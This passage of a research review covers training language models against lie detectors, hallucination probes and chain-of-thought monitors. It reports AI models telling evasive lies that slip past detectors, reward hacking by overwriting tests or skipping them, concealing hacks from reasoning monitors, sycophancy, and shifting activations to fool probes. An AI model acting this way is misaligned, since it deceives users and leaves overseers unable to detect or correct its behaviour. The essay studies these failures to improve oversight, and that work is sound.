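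The reviewers were simulated. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, a truthful response 1 and a detected lie −1. For each pair, the probability of preferring the lie was

P(lie preferred) = e^R_lie / (e^R_lie + e^R_truth).

With these rewards, reviewers prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. For a detected lie, the formula gives e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹), or about 12%, but the paper gives 5%. A reward difference of 3 would produce 5%, and that is the gap between an undetected and a detected lie, so the authors may have compared the wrong pair. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026), a follow-up that both original authors worked on, uses the same rewards and gives about 12%.

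The detector affects only these labels. After labelling, Cundy and Gleave fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses to create a reference model, then trained it further with either DPO, which needs no reward model, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.

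This is less direct than subtracting a probe's score from the reward, as Papadatos and Freedman did for sycophancy. It is also less direct than using a probe to reward factual accuracy or penalising a model's written reasoning. But the model still has an incentive to avoid the detector, because the reward model can learn which lies the detector tends to miss.

### When training produced honesty and when it produced evasion

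GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers to new prompts were deceptive, without using the detector. GPT-4o agreed with human judges 91% of the time. The table gives results for three models on the same 100 prompts.

| Training algorithm | Detector's TPR during labelling | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B lied about 22% of the time, mostly when the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant or when the lie was trivial. Two of the three trained models lied less than that, so training suppressed their lying on these prompts, even though the simulated reviewers still preferred any lie that the detector missed. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the models would also be more honest on other subjects.

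The second model is a clear case of concealment. Its lies became far more common, and almost all of them scored below the labelling threshold.

With GRPO, the result changed abruptly from mostly honest to mostly deceptive models as the lie detector's true positive rate (TPR) decreased. Deception exceeded 85% at low TPRs and stayed under 25% at high ones. The paper gives the turning point as about 60%, 70% or 75% in different places, partly because it used two kinds of reward model. The more capable kind, which learned from the exact rewards instead of from noisy preferences, continued to produce deceptive models at higher TPRs because it was better at identifying lies that would go undetected.

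With DPO, by contrast, the deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse and stayed under 25% at realistic TPRs. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each one, so it can isolate the features that make a lie succeed. DPO trains on one fixed pair of answers per question and mostly learns how often reviewers prefer lies in general. At a TPR of 82%, the preference formula implies that reviewers prefer the lie in about 23% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers.

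DPO looks safer here partly because the model learns less from it. Algorithms that train on the model's own answers generally outperform DPO, so a developer who chooses DPO to avoid deception may also lose some of the intended improvement.

The KL penalty also affected honesty. At a TPR of about 70%, weakening it sharply increased deception, and with a coefficient below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Strengthening it pushed the rate of lying towards zero. At a TPR of about 90%, the effect was much smaller. Very weak penalties also damaged the writing. With a coefficient of 0.001, every answer used a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", followed by a few words from the prompt. At the default of 0.1, the answers were varied and fluent, so a developer could not have spotted the deceptive models by looking for strange text.

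### Why lying paid even with a fairly good detector

Suppose the detector catches a share *t* of lies. A lie chosen at random from the dataset then earns, on average,

−1 × *t* + 2 × (1 − *t*) = 2 − 3*t*.

The truth gets a reward of 1, so a random lie gets a higher average reward only if *t* is below one third. The threshold is similar for the simulated preferences, where reviewers prefer a random lie more than half the time only if *t* is below about 0.38. Yet deception still dominated when *t* was as high as 0.6 or 0.7. When *t* was 0.57, the average reward for a random lie was only 0.29, but the trained model lied in 93% of its answers.

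Cundy and Gleave give the formula but do not compare the one-third threshold with their results. The likely explanation, inferred from their numbers, is that training favours lies that the detector misses instead of sampling lies at random. If the detector misses a particular kind of lie with probability *m*, the expected reward for that kind is 2*m* − (1 − *m*), or 3*m* − 1, which exceeds the reward for telling the truth whenever *m* is above two thirds. A detector with a TPR of 70% may catch nearly every blunt denial and miss nearly every evasive one. Blunt denials would then receive a reward of about −1 and evasive ones about 2, so the model would learn to be evasive. Its incentive to lie depends on the most rewarding lie it can find, not on the overall TPR, which is measured on the lies in the dataset.

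By this argument, even a detector with a TPR of 95% leaves some lies that the model could gain from telling. The reward model's inability to identify those lies seems to have protected the model. The preference data contained 58,500 deceptive responses. At a TPR of 57%, about 25,000 of them went undetected, which is plenty to learn from. At 95%, only about 2,900 did, among more than 55,000 that the detector caught. The more capable reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the TPR was 70%, but only about 35% when it was 88%.

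Cundy and Gleave doubt that this difference is large enough to explain the whole change, because the rate of lying rose from about 25% to about 90% over the same range. But a small change in the learned reward can have a large effect on behaviour. If training with a KL penalty reached its optimum, the probability of each response would be proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(R/k), where R is the reward and k is the KL coefficient. (This leaves out some smaller terms that Cundy and Gleave used.) Suppose that undetected lies make up 5% of the reference model's responses and k is 0.1. They rise to about 51% of responses if the reward model scores them 0.3 above truthful responses, and almost disappear if it scores them 0.3 below. A modest improvement in the reward model could therefore take a system from frequent undetected lies to almost none.

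The same formula may explain why a strong KL penalty helped. If undetected lies start at 5% of responses and earn one point more reward than truthful responses, they rise to 99.9% when k is 0.1 but only to 28% when k is 0.5. The penalty limits how far the model can shift toward lying, although undetected lies still earn more reward. This protection depends on starting from a reference model that seldom lies.

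If expensive reviewers instead checked a random share *c* of responses, a lie would earn an average reward of 2 − 3*c* however the model worded it, and the one-third threshold would hold exactly. But deterring lies this way would cost more. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a cheap detector catches 80% of them. SOLiD needs 18,000 expensive reviews, including those used to train the detector. The same number of random checks would cover 15% of responses and leave a lie worth about 1.5 on average, so the model would still gain by lying. With the detector, a random lie earns −0.4 on average. Developers might therefore use such a detector despite the risk, but the saving lasts only while the model's lies resemble those the detector was trained to catch.

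### How the lies changed

For labelling and the main evaluation, the researchers scored each answer by passing its text through the original Llama and applying the probe to that model's activations, not those of the model in training. The trained model could therefore evade the detector only through the text it wrote. In red-team studies, researchers have trained models specifically to defeat monitors that read the models' own activations, and have succeeded against some designs but not others.

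Cundy and Gleave illustrate the detector's behavior with a virtual museum exhibit about a company called PioneerTech. A visitor asks whether anyone has independently verified the company's environmental achievements, which the assistant knows are invented. The detector put the probability that a plain "yes" was a lie above 0.9999, and it scored the same lie similarly high in Russian and in verse. Inserting "not" to make the sentence true reduced the score almost to zero, so the detector was evidently responding to more than a few suspicious words.

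The researchers could still fool the detector with a handwritten lie that borrowed phrases common in truthful answers, such as "unfortunately" and "I need to inform you", which lowered the score to 0.07. A model trained with GRPO against a detector with a TPR of about 70% found other ways to evade detection. One of its answers described the exhibit as based on public reports, added that "No independent verification is required", and scored 0.0006. Another stated that nobody had verified the claims but still presented them as real goals, and scored close to zero. This second answer is less misleading than a plain "yes", so evading the detector can involve becoming somewhat more truthful.

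A stricter threshold would have caught many of the lies from the model that lied 93% of the time, though it would also have raised more false alarms. Many of these lies scored much higher than honest answers do, but still below the threshold used in training. This makes sense because the labels gave no extra reward for scoring far below that threshold. A developer could therefore use a stricter threshold for monitoring and leave it out of training. This works less well for a model that lies only occasionally. The DPO model's answers also had raised scores, but 85% of them were truthful, so a stricter threshold would mostly have flagged honest answers.

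Lies that evade the detector may also evade the independent judge. Cundy and Gleave counted a response as deceptive only if the prompt directly contradicted it. Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to include omissions and other misleading answers. For a model trained at a TPR of 70%, the judge classified 57.5% of answers as deceptive under the old instructions and 74.0% under the new ones. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without knowing which instructions had produced which verdict agreed with the new verdict in 28. In one case, a museum's assistant knew that a prized Ming vase was probably counterfeit. When the curator asked whether the collection was ready for a gala, it gave a cheerful answer about a Chippendale desk and did not mention the vase.

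The two judges' rates were much closer for the original model, at 23.5% and 30.0%. Training had moved the model towards the kind of deception that the old judge tended to miss. The low rates of lying in the 2025 experiments may therefore be somewhat underestimated, although with the new judge, better detectors still generally led to less deception.

### Larger models and less familiar lies

Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the experiment to Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with up to 32 billion. Because the same KL coefficient restrains some models more than others, they adjusted it during training to keep each model's divergence from its reference model near 0.15.

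With a detector true positive rate (TPR) of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. A lie counted as undetected if its score was below 0.999, whatever threshold had been used in training. Deception also changed less abruptly with TPR than in the 2025 experiments, which the researchers attribute mainly to controlling the KL penalty differently and training the reward model for less time.

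It is less clear how much of the improvement with size came from the detector. Before training, the smallest models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, often because they invented things, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. At TPRs of 80% or below, larger reward models learned a stronger preference for undetected lies. In a statistical analysis, this preference and the reference model's own rate of lying affected the final result about equally in most of the experiments. Larger models probably stayed more honest largely because they started out that way, so large models that began with a habit of lying might not show the same trend.

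Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a new probe on the trained models' own activations and used it to recalculate undetected deception for the 8B and 70B models. The results barely changed, which suggests that changes inside the models hadn't made the original detector outdated. The new probe also struggled with the lies the original missed, presumably because both had learned from the same kind of examples. A probe trained on labelled examples of the new lies might do better.

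In most of the 2025 experiments, the detector was trained on the same kind of conversation as the model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets of true and false statements, the resulting models were still fairly honest, but the detectors raised many more false alarms. The table gives the share of honest answers flagged at a true positive rate of 90%.

| Model | Detector trained on DolusChat | Detector trained on other data |
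|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.3% | 3.7% to 14% |
| Qwen 32B | 1.9% | 43% to 67% |

If reviewers have to check half of all honest answers, the method saves little money. A similar problem arose when the detector was trained on text from other models and then used to classify responses from the model in training. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the 8B model's truthful responses.

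A more serious problem is that the detector missed most spontaneous lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually collected the model's own lies by instructing it to deceive, but it sometimes lied without being told to. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers to the same question almost perfectly. For spontaneous lies, it ranked the lie above the truthful answer only 53% to 72% of the time, depending on the model and the detector's training data. At the threshold in use, it flagged 9% of spontaneous lies by the 8B model and 2% of those by the 70B model. Many of these lies were subtle, and some disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did, so the labels are debatable. Still, the result shows that a detector with an excellent TPR on one set of lies can miss most of another. If reviewers prefer subtle lies, training can easily teach a model to tell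 lies that such a detector misses.

Both studies also tried a version that rejects every flagged response without sending it to a reviewer, so truthful answers that trigger the detector also earn −1. It produced similar results with far fewer expensive labels. In Cundy and Gleave's 2025 study, one model trained this way at a TPR of 95% lied much more than expected. They suggested that the false alarms had given the reward model extra information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this increase, even when the detector flagged about half of truthful answers.

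### Recommendations and their limits

Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors with a true positive rate above 90% on the relevant data, preferring algorithms that don't explore, such as DPO, keeping a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model, and monitoring the trained model with a detector that wasn't used for labelling. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that the detector's training data should match the fine-tuning data, which they consider the most important single choice.

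Some of this advice may be hard to follow in a large commercial system. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties. Preference learning is also becoming a smaller part of training as developers rely more on tasks with automatically checkable answers. Neither study tested training on such tasks. The simulated reviewers followed a fixed rule, always compared a truthful response with a deceptive one, and could not prefer a more useful honest answer to a less useful one, so the experiments can't show how much helpfulness a developer would give up for honesty.

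The incentive is much the same for sycophancy. Training against a detector that catches open praise but misses tactful omissions would teach the assistant to avoid mentioning a poem's weak couplet instead of calling it moving.

However, good labels are harder to obtain. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models to recognise their own lies, including cases where a model dropped a belief to agree with the user. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types. Detectors trained on some forms of sycophancy worked fairly well on others. The researchers first labelled an answer as sycophantic whenever it moved towards the user's view. Many of these answers had probably changed by chance, and a stricter review by GPT-5 rejected a large share of them.

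Hopkins and colleagues suspect that a detector trained on such labels may just learn to recognise agreement. If so, the version of SOLiD that rejects every flagged response would also penalise justified agreement. A careful reviewer would correct those mistakes, so paying for review may be worthwhile for sycophancy, even though the version without it worked about as well for lies.

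## Experiments on probes as rewards for factual accuracy

A detector can also flag a model's likely mistakes so that training can reward the model for fixing them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes this way to reduce hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their system produced 58% fewer hallucinations, and they found no sign that the model had learned to fool the probes. However, most of the reduction came from running the probes while the model was writing. Without them, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original.

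Probes are attractive here mainly because they cost less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, would have cost at least $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800.

### From a doubtful claim to a reward

To build the probes, the researchers had Gemma answer about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini extracted about 65 claims from each answer, looked them up, and found 23% of the claims unsupported. Gemma then tried to correct or retract many of the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The researchers trained four probes on Gemini's labels. One finds claims in a text, one estimates the probability that a claim is false, one grades corrections, and one grades retractions.

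Each training step then works as follows:

1. The model in training answers a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the answer. The first probe uses the copy's activations to locate claims, and the second flags those with at least a 70% probability of being false.
3. In a separate prompt, the model in training learns that a grader has flagged one of the claims. It decides whether to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and writes a short passage doing so. It makes 32 attempts at each claim.
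4. The frozen copy processes each passage, and the correction or retraction probe estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error. The copy also serves as a judge of whether the passage is readable and specific.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the passages that scored above average for that claim more likely, with a KL penalty.

The reward for a correction is the probe's estimate, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Vague passages receive 0 and unreadable ones −0.2. Because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, the reward for a retraction is at most about 0.62, and an adjustable deduction is meant to keep retractions at 40% of the total. The model learned to retract errors before it learned to correct them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted about half of the errors that the probes caught, up from 13%, but corrected fewer than 3%. By step 360, with the deduction in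 force, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%.

### What the 58% consists of

When the finished system flags a claim, the model writes 32 candidate passages, and the reward probes help select one to insert into the answer. The model then continues writing from there. The table shows the reduction in false claims per answer, averaged over three random seeds.

| Setup | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
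|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after subtracting the errors that corrections resolve | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest part, 35 percentage points, comes from inserting corrections into the text, which makes the model more careful in what it writes next. The last 13 points come from the corrections themselves, which resolve an average of 3.1 errors per answer but also replace or withdraw 0.9 true claims that the probes flagged by mistake.

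Only the fall from 17.5 to 15.8 measures a change in unaided behaviour, and it is a side effect, because the training rewarded the correcting passages and not the original answers. Much of the remaining reduction doesn't depend on training, since the original Gemma already had 31% fewer hallucinations with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions did not reduce unaided hallucinations in the one run evaluated, so reinforcement learning achieved something that the labelled examples alone did not.

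Training also made the model give in too easily. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma stood by it between 29% and 44% of the time, but the trained model almost never did. The reward rules cover only corrections and retractions, so defending a claim probably earned no reward. This resembles "Are you sure?" sycophancy, except that the model gives in to a grader instead of a user. It does little harm here because 88% of the flagged claims are false, but it would be a serious flaw in a method for reducing sycophancy.

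### Checks for concealment

The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it did not reduce its hallucinations just by saying less. Its writing did not become noticeably worse either. In a blind comparison of 999 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

The monitoring probes caught 61% of the falsehoods in the trained model's unaided answers, and the paper's full results give 62% for the original model. The similar rates suggest that the model did not learn to write falsehoods that these probes miss. However, training did not penalize the model when these probes flagged a false claim, so it created no incentive to evade them.

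The reward probes are a better test, because the model was trained to raise their scores. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 passages, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's own. The chosen passages resolved about 55% of the caught errors in both cases, so training had apparently not changed the activations in a way that made the probes less reliable.

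This may be partly because the model had not changed much. The average KL divergence between the two models' predictions was below 0.02 per token. In a preliminary experiment, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that some models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost the same activations as their originals. It excluded them from its main analysis because a model that has barely changed can't show whether a probe survives change. Training Gemma for longer would be a harder test.

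None of these checks would reveal false corrections that the probes mistake for true ones. The results rely on Gemini to catch these, but Gemini also labelled the probes' training data, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of false correction, the probes will learn to reward it, and the final evaluation will count it as a success. Web search should prevent many such mistakes. The researchers also checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they disagreed with Gemini. Human fact-checkers or a different grader would make the result more convincing.

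### Why evasion paid less than in the lie-detector study

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the model learned to fix its errors instead of evading the probes because fixing them was easier to learn. They caution that more optimisation could change this. Their rewards also gave the model less incentive to evade the probes than Cundy and Gleave's did.

| | Lie-detector study | Hallucination study |
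|---|---|---|
| Model whose activations the probe uses | Original Llama | Original Gemma |
| Reward for a truthful answer or true correction | 1 | Up to 0.95 |
| Reward for a falsehood that the probe misses | 2 | Up to 0.95 |
| Reward for a falsehood that the probe catches | −1 | As low as 0.1 |

Under Cundy and Gleave's rewards, a model could gain by lying. In the hallucination study, a false correction could at best earn as much as a true one, so a model that knew the right answer would gain nothing by giving a wrong one. Reinforcement learning will tend to favour whichever kind of correction the model finds more easily.

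The model still has some incentive to bluff when it doesn't know the answer. An honest retraction earns at most 0.62, while an invented correction that the probe rates at 0.8 can earn 0.8. The paper doesn't measure how often this happened, but even with the best of 32 passages, the finished system mishandled 42% of the errors it caught. In one randomly chosen example, the model "corrected" a claim about surgical instruments by denying that a prominent early manufacturer called Codman & Shurtleff had existed, though it was a real company in Boston. The selection procedure picks the highest-scoring passage of the winning type, so the probe had scored this false correction above the alternatives.

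### Reading a frozen copy

With a frozen copy, as with a separate reward model, the model in training can affect its score only by changing its wording. In the lie-detector study, that was still enough to evade the detector. Running a frozen copy alongside the model in training also takes more memory.

Other work at Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues also worked, gives the safeguard some support. Fel and colleagues used a probe on a frozen copy of the model to reward harmless answers. At the same level of usefulness, their model was less harmful than models trained against probes that kept updating, and probes could monitor it more reliably afterwards. In a separate experiment, they trained a model against reward hacking, which means earning reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Training with gradients flowing through the probe's score suppressed reward hacking but made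 the original probe much less reliable, though a refitted linear probe still worked.

Updating the probe during training is another possible safeguard. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained a model by passing gradients directly through probes on its activations. When the probe stayed fixed, the model soon moved its activations to the harmless side of the probe's boundary but kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probe after each training step made harmful answers much rarer. The same method made another model more honest on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. After training, new probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty.

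The harmless answers were sometimes odd, as when one trained model responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The probe and a KL penalty were the only training signals, so nothing rewarded harmful answers. As in the hallucination study, training therefore put less pressure on the model to conceal the unwanted behaviour than it would have if the main reward had favoured that behaviour.

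The type of probe may also matter. According to *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), an earlier study found that models could learn to evade standard linear probes, but not probes that use attention to combine activations across tokens or that take the highest score. Prasad and colleagues used attention-based probes. But the model still evaded attention-based probes in a later set of experiments, where the reward gave it an incentive to misbehave.

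### When the main reward favours the behaviour

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on three tasks with loopholes, repeating each experiment ten times. Their probes used the activations of the model being trained, which they consider the most realistic setup for large-scale reinforcement learning.

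In the coding task, the model could pass by overwriting the tests. Penalizing answers that the probe flagged didn't prevent this in most runs. The model first learned to write hacks that the probe already failed to flag. Later its activations shifted too, so that the same text scored lower than it would have on the original model. This happened even though no gradient passed through the probe, so withholding gradients does not reliably protect it. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through it, but they used different tasks and models.

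Dropping flagged answers from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the shift in activations, but the model could still learn hacks worded in ways the probe missed. Simulated detectors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate worked at least as well as real detectors with equal or higher accuracy before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit, so a detector's accuracy before training matters less than whether its mistakes are predictable.

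The second task was to write short biographies, with a reward that gave double weight to detail. The model learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of its claims that were correct fell from 23% to 11%. Penalising answers flagged by a hallucination probe made no difference, and an improved procedure reduced fabrication by only 9 percentage points. Using a strong language model as a judge suppressed it completely.

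These results probably differ from those of Prasad and colleagues for more than one reason. Their reward did not favour invented detail, and their probe was much better, with an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out claims compared with 0.68 for the biography probe. The biography probe also detected only about 30% of the hallucinations that emerged during training.

The third task tested sycophancy directly by having the model answer patients' medical questions, each followed by a leading question that suggested the right answer half the time. One wrong suggestion was "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums and protect against cavities?" An answer earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 if it agreed with a wrong suggestion. The model initially got only about 25% of the training questions right, so answering from its own knowledge would earn about 0.25 on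 average, while always following the suggestion would earn 0.75. The model became more sycophantic, and also began to say "You're absolutely right" more often, although nothing rewarded that phrase.

A penalty based on a sycophancy probe did not help at first. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's threshold, replaced hard questions with easier ones and dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them. This reduced sycophancy by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without leading questions, and accuracy fell by only about 1 point. They measured how often the model accepted wrong suggestions on test questions, so this is evidence that the training suppressed the behaviour and didn't just lower probe scores. But on a separate test set, the lower threshold caught 75% of sycophantic answers and also flagged 48% of non-sycophantic ones.

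Prasad and colleagues name sycophancy as a target for future work but did not test it. To work on sycophancy, their method would need to reward the model for standing by correct answers. It would also need individual responses in which a probe can detect sycophancy. In the preference data that Fel and colleagues used for their sycophancy experiment, a language model judged fewer than 1% of responses to be sycophantic. Adjusting the reward with a probe worked no better in that experiment than lowering the learning rate.

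## What happened when models' written reasoning was penalised

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A detector can read this text instead of the model's activations. The detector is usually a second language model, known as a monitor. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning outperform monitors that see only a model's actions, and longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls the opportunity to monitor reasoning "new and fragile".

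Concealment is easier to count when a model writes out its reasoning. Suppose an assistant writes "The user likes this poem, so I should be encouraging" and then praises the final couplet. A monitor would flag that sentence, and a developer could penalise the assistant for writing it. The assistant might then judge the poem on its merits, or it might still praise the couplet but omit the sentence. A researcher can tell which happened by comparing the assistant's behaviour with its written reasoning. Making the same comparison with a probe requires labelling new responses and training a new classifier.

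The experiments so far have mostly studied reward hacking instead of sycophancy, because reward hacking is easier to verify. For example, anyone reading the code can see if a program skips its own tests.

### A monitor's verdict in the reward

The best-known experiment, described at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), is by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained reasoning models to fix code in realistic programming environments and rewarded them for passing the tests. The models found many ways to pass without doing the work. Some made the program exit before the tests could fail, some made the test software skip the tests, and one decompiled files containing the solution, which someone had accidentally left in the environment. A monitor that read the models' reasoning detected these hacks far more accurately than one that saw only their actions.

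The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. After a small amount of training, the penalised model was more capable than the baseline and hacked no more often. With further training, it continued to hack but learned to produce reasoning that the monitor did not flag.

The researchers could track the true rate of cheating in a simpler task, built around one hack that was easy to detect. Without the penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on. With the penalty, it cheated less but still at a fairly high rate, and the remaining hacks did not trigger the monitor. The penalty therefore suppressed some of the cheating and concealed the rest. A developer who had only the monitor would have thought the model had stopped cheating. Rejecting responses that the monitor flagged, instead of training on its output, did not help much either.

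Mowshowitz says the early gain occurs because giving up the hack is easier to learn than hacking without getting caught, so the model learns that first, even though undetected hacking earns the most reward. Prasad and colleagues gave a similar reason why their model tended to fix its errors instead of fooling the probes. If this explanation is right, a short experiment can end during the early gain and give a misleadingly good result.

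Baker and colleagues distinguish two ways a monitor can fail. The reasoning may be unfaithful, meaning it lacks some of the information relevant to predicting a behaviour, or it may be illegible, meaning the information is there but the monitor cannot interpret it. The formula for an adversary's loss separates the same two causes. A better monitor can solve a legibility problem but cannot recover information that the reasoning omits.

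### A training run at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the same effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the outcome as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

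Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26% in relative terms, while hacking-related wording in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end.

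| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

By this estimate, open hacks fell by about a tenth while silent hacks quadrupled. Counting only hacking-related words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was getting worse.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reward could no longer depend on the reasoning. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty very probably caused the fall in such wording in the first run. The comparison covers only the wording, and the 26% rise in hacking might have come from ordinary reinforcement learning, which tends to increase hacking wherever hacks earn reward. The first run does show that the penalty failed to stop the rise. Unlike the OpenAI experiment, it gives no sign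 that the penalty even partly suppressed hacking, though it is only one small run.

### Supervising the answer can change the reasoning

One response to these results is to base the reward only on the model's final output, using a monitor that has no access to the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that this can still make the reasoning less informative, through two mechanisms.

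The first is generalisation. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may also start to make its reasoning look safe.

The second mechanism comes from how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let x be the prompt, z the reasoning and y the answer, and suppose the reward R(y) depends on the answer alone. The gradient of the average reward is

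E[R(y) × (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y|x, z))].

The second term makes rewarded answers more likely given the reasoning. The first makes the reasoning that preceded them more likely, even though nobody graded it. As an invented example, suppose a model writes frank reasoning half the time and safe-looking reasoning the other half. Its answers pass the output monitor 60% of the time after frank reasoning and 90% of the time after safe-looking reasoning. If passing earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.75. Safe-looking reasoning averages 0.15 more than that and frank reasoning 0.15 less, so training shifts the model towards safe-looking reasoning.

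Some of this shift may be harmless. If the model's reasoning looks safe because the model has stopped considering the hack, its behaviour has improved too. The danger is a bad answer that passes the output monitor, because a reader then can't detect the problem from the reasoning either. For example, an assistant trained to make its comments on poems look impartial could learn to write impartial-looking reasoning for comments that still follow the user's taste.

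The paper introduces two mitigations that address the two mechanisms. Together they achieve a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that monitorability or task performance can improve without the other getting worse. One possible approach to the second mechanism, based on the formula, is to leave the output monitor's penalty out of the ∇log π(z|x) term while keeping the task reward there. The model would still learn to reason well but would gain nothing from reasoning that merely precedes safe-looking answers.

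Outcome-based training doesn't always damage the reasoning. Earlier work had reported that reasoning became more informative in the early stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* studied this kind of training and found that the improvement depends strongly on the training data, and that diverse data and instruction-following examples are critical.

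A strong KL penalty helped keep models honest in the lie-detector experiments, but it may work differently here. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* mentions work by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) in which KL penalties caused unfaithful reasoning. This may be because the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. It would then keep the reasoning close to what a reference model that did not hack would write, while the task reward changed what the model did.

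### Accidental grading in released models

Developers have also graded reasoning by mistake in models they later released. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) disclosed that this happened in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several of the company's Instant and mini models, despite a policy against it. OpenAI discovered the problem with a new automated system and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reported that Anthropic's reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

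These cases differ from the Google run mainly in how much pressure reached the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty graders handled 1.5% of the episodes, and their scores did not measurably depend on the reasoning they could see. A standard test of monitorability also gave similar results throughout the affected training. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and various amounts of training were not enough to change them. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than the training of any released model.

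In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, mostly agrees with OpenAI but explains how a small, important effect could have been missed. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only then, this would happen in 15 of every million episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Commercial training runs are so long that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals, and the results of a general monitorability test would not change. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similarly worrying goals at perhaps 3%, and thinks OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

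Redwood's article on Anthropic suggests that developers catch such errors by taking random training episodes, altering only the reasoning and checking whether the reward changes. This applies the logic of the poem test to the grader. It would show whether the reward depends directly on the reasoning, but it would miss the indirect effects of supervising outputs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that those effects matter more for Anthropic's models, which don't sharply separate their thinking from their output and sometimes think in the output itself.

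### The rule against training on detectors

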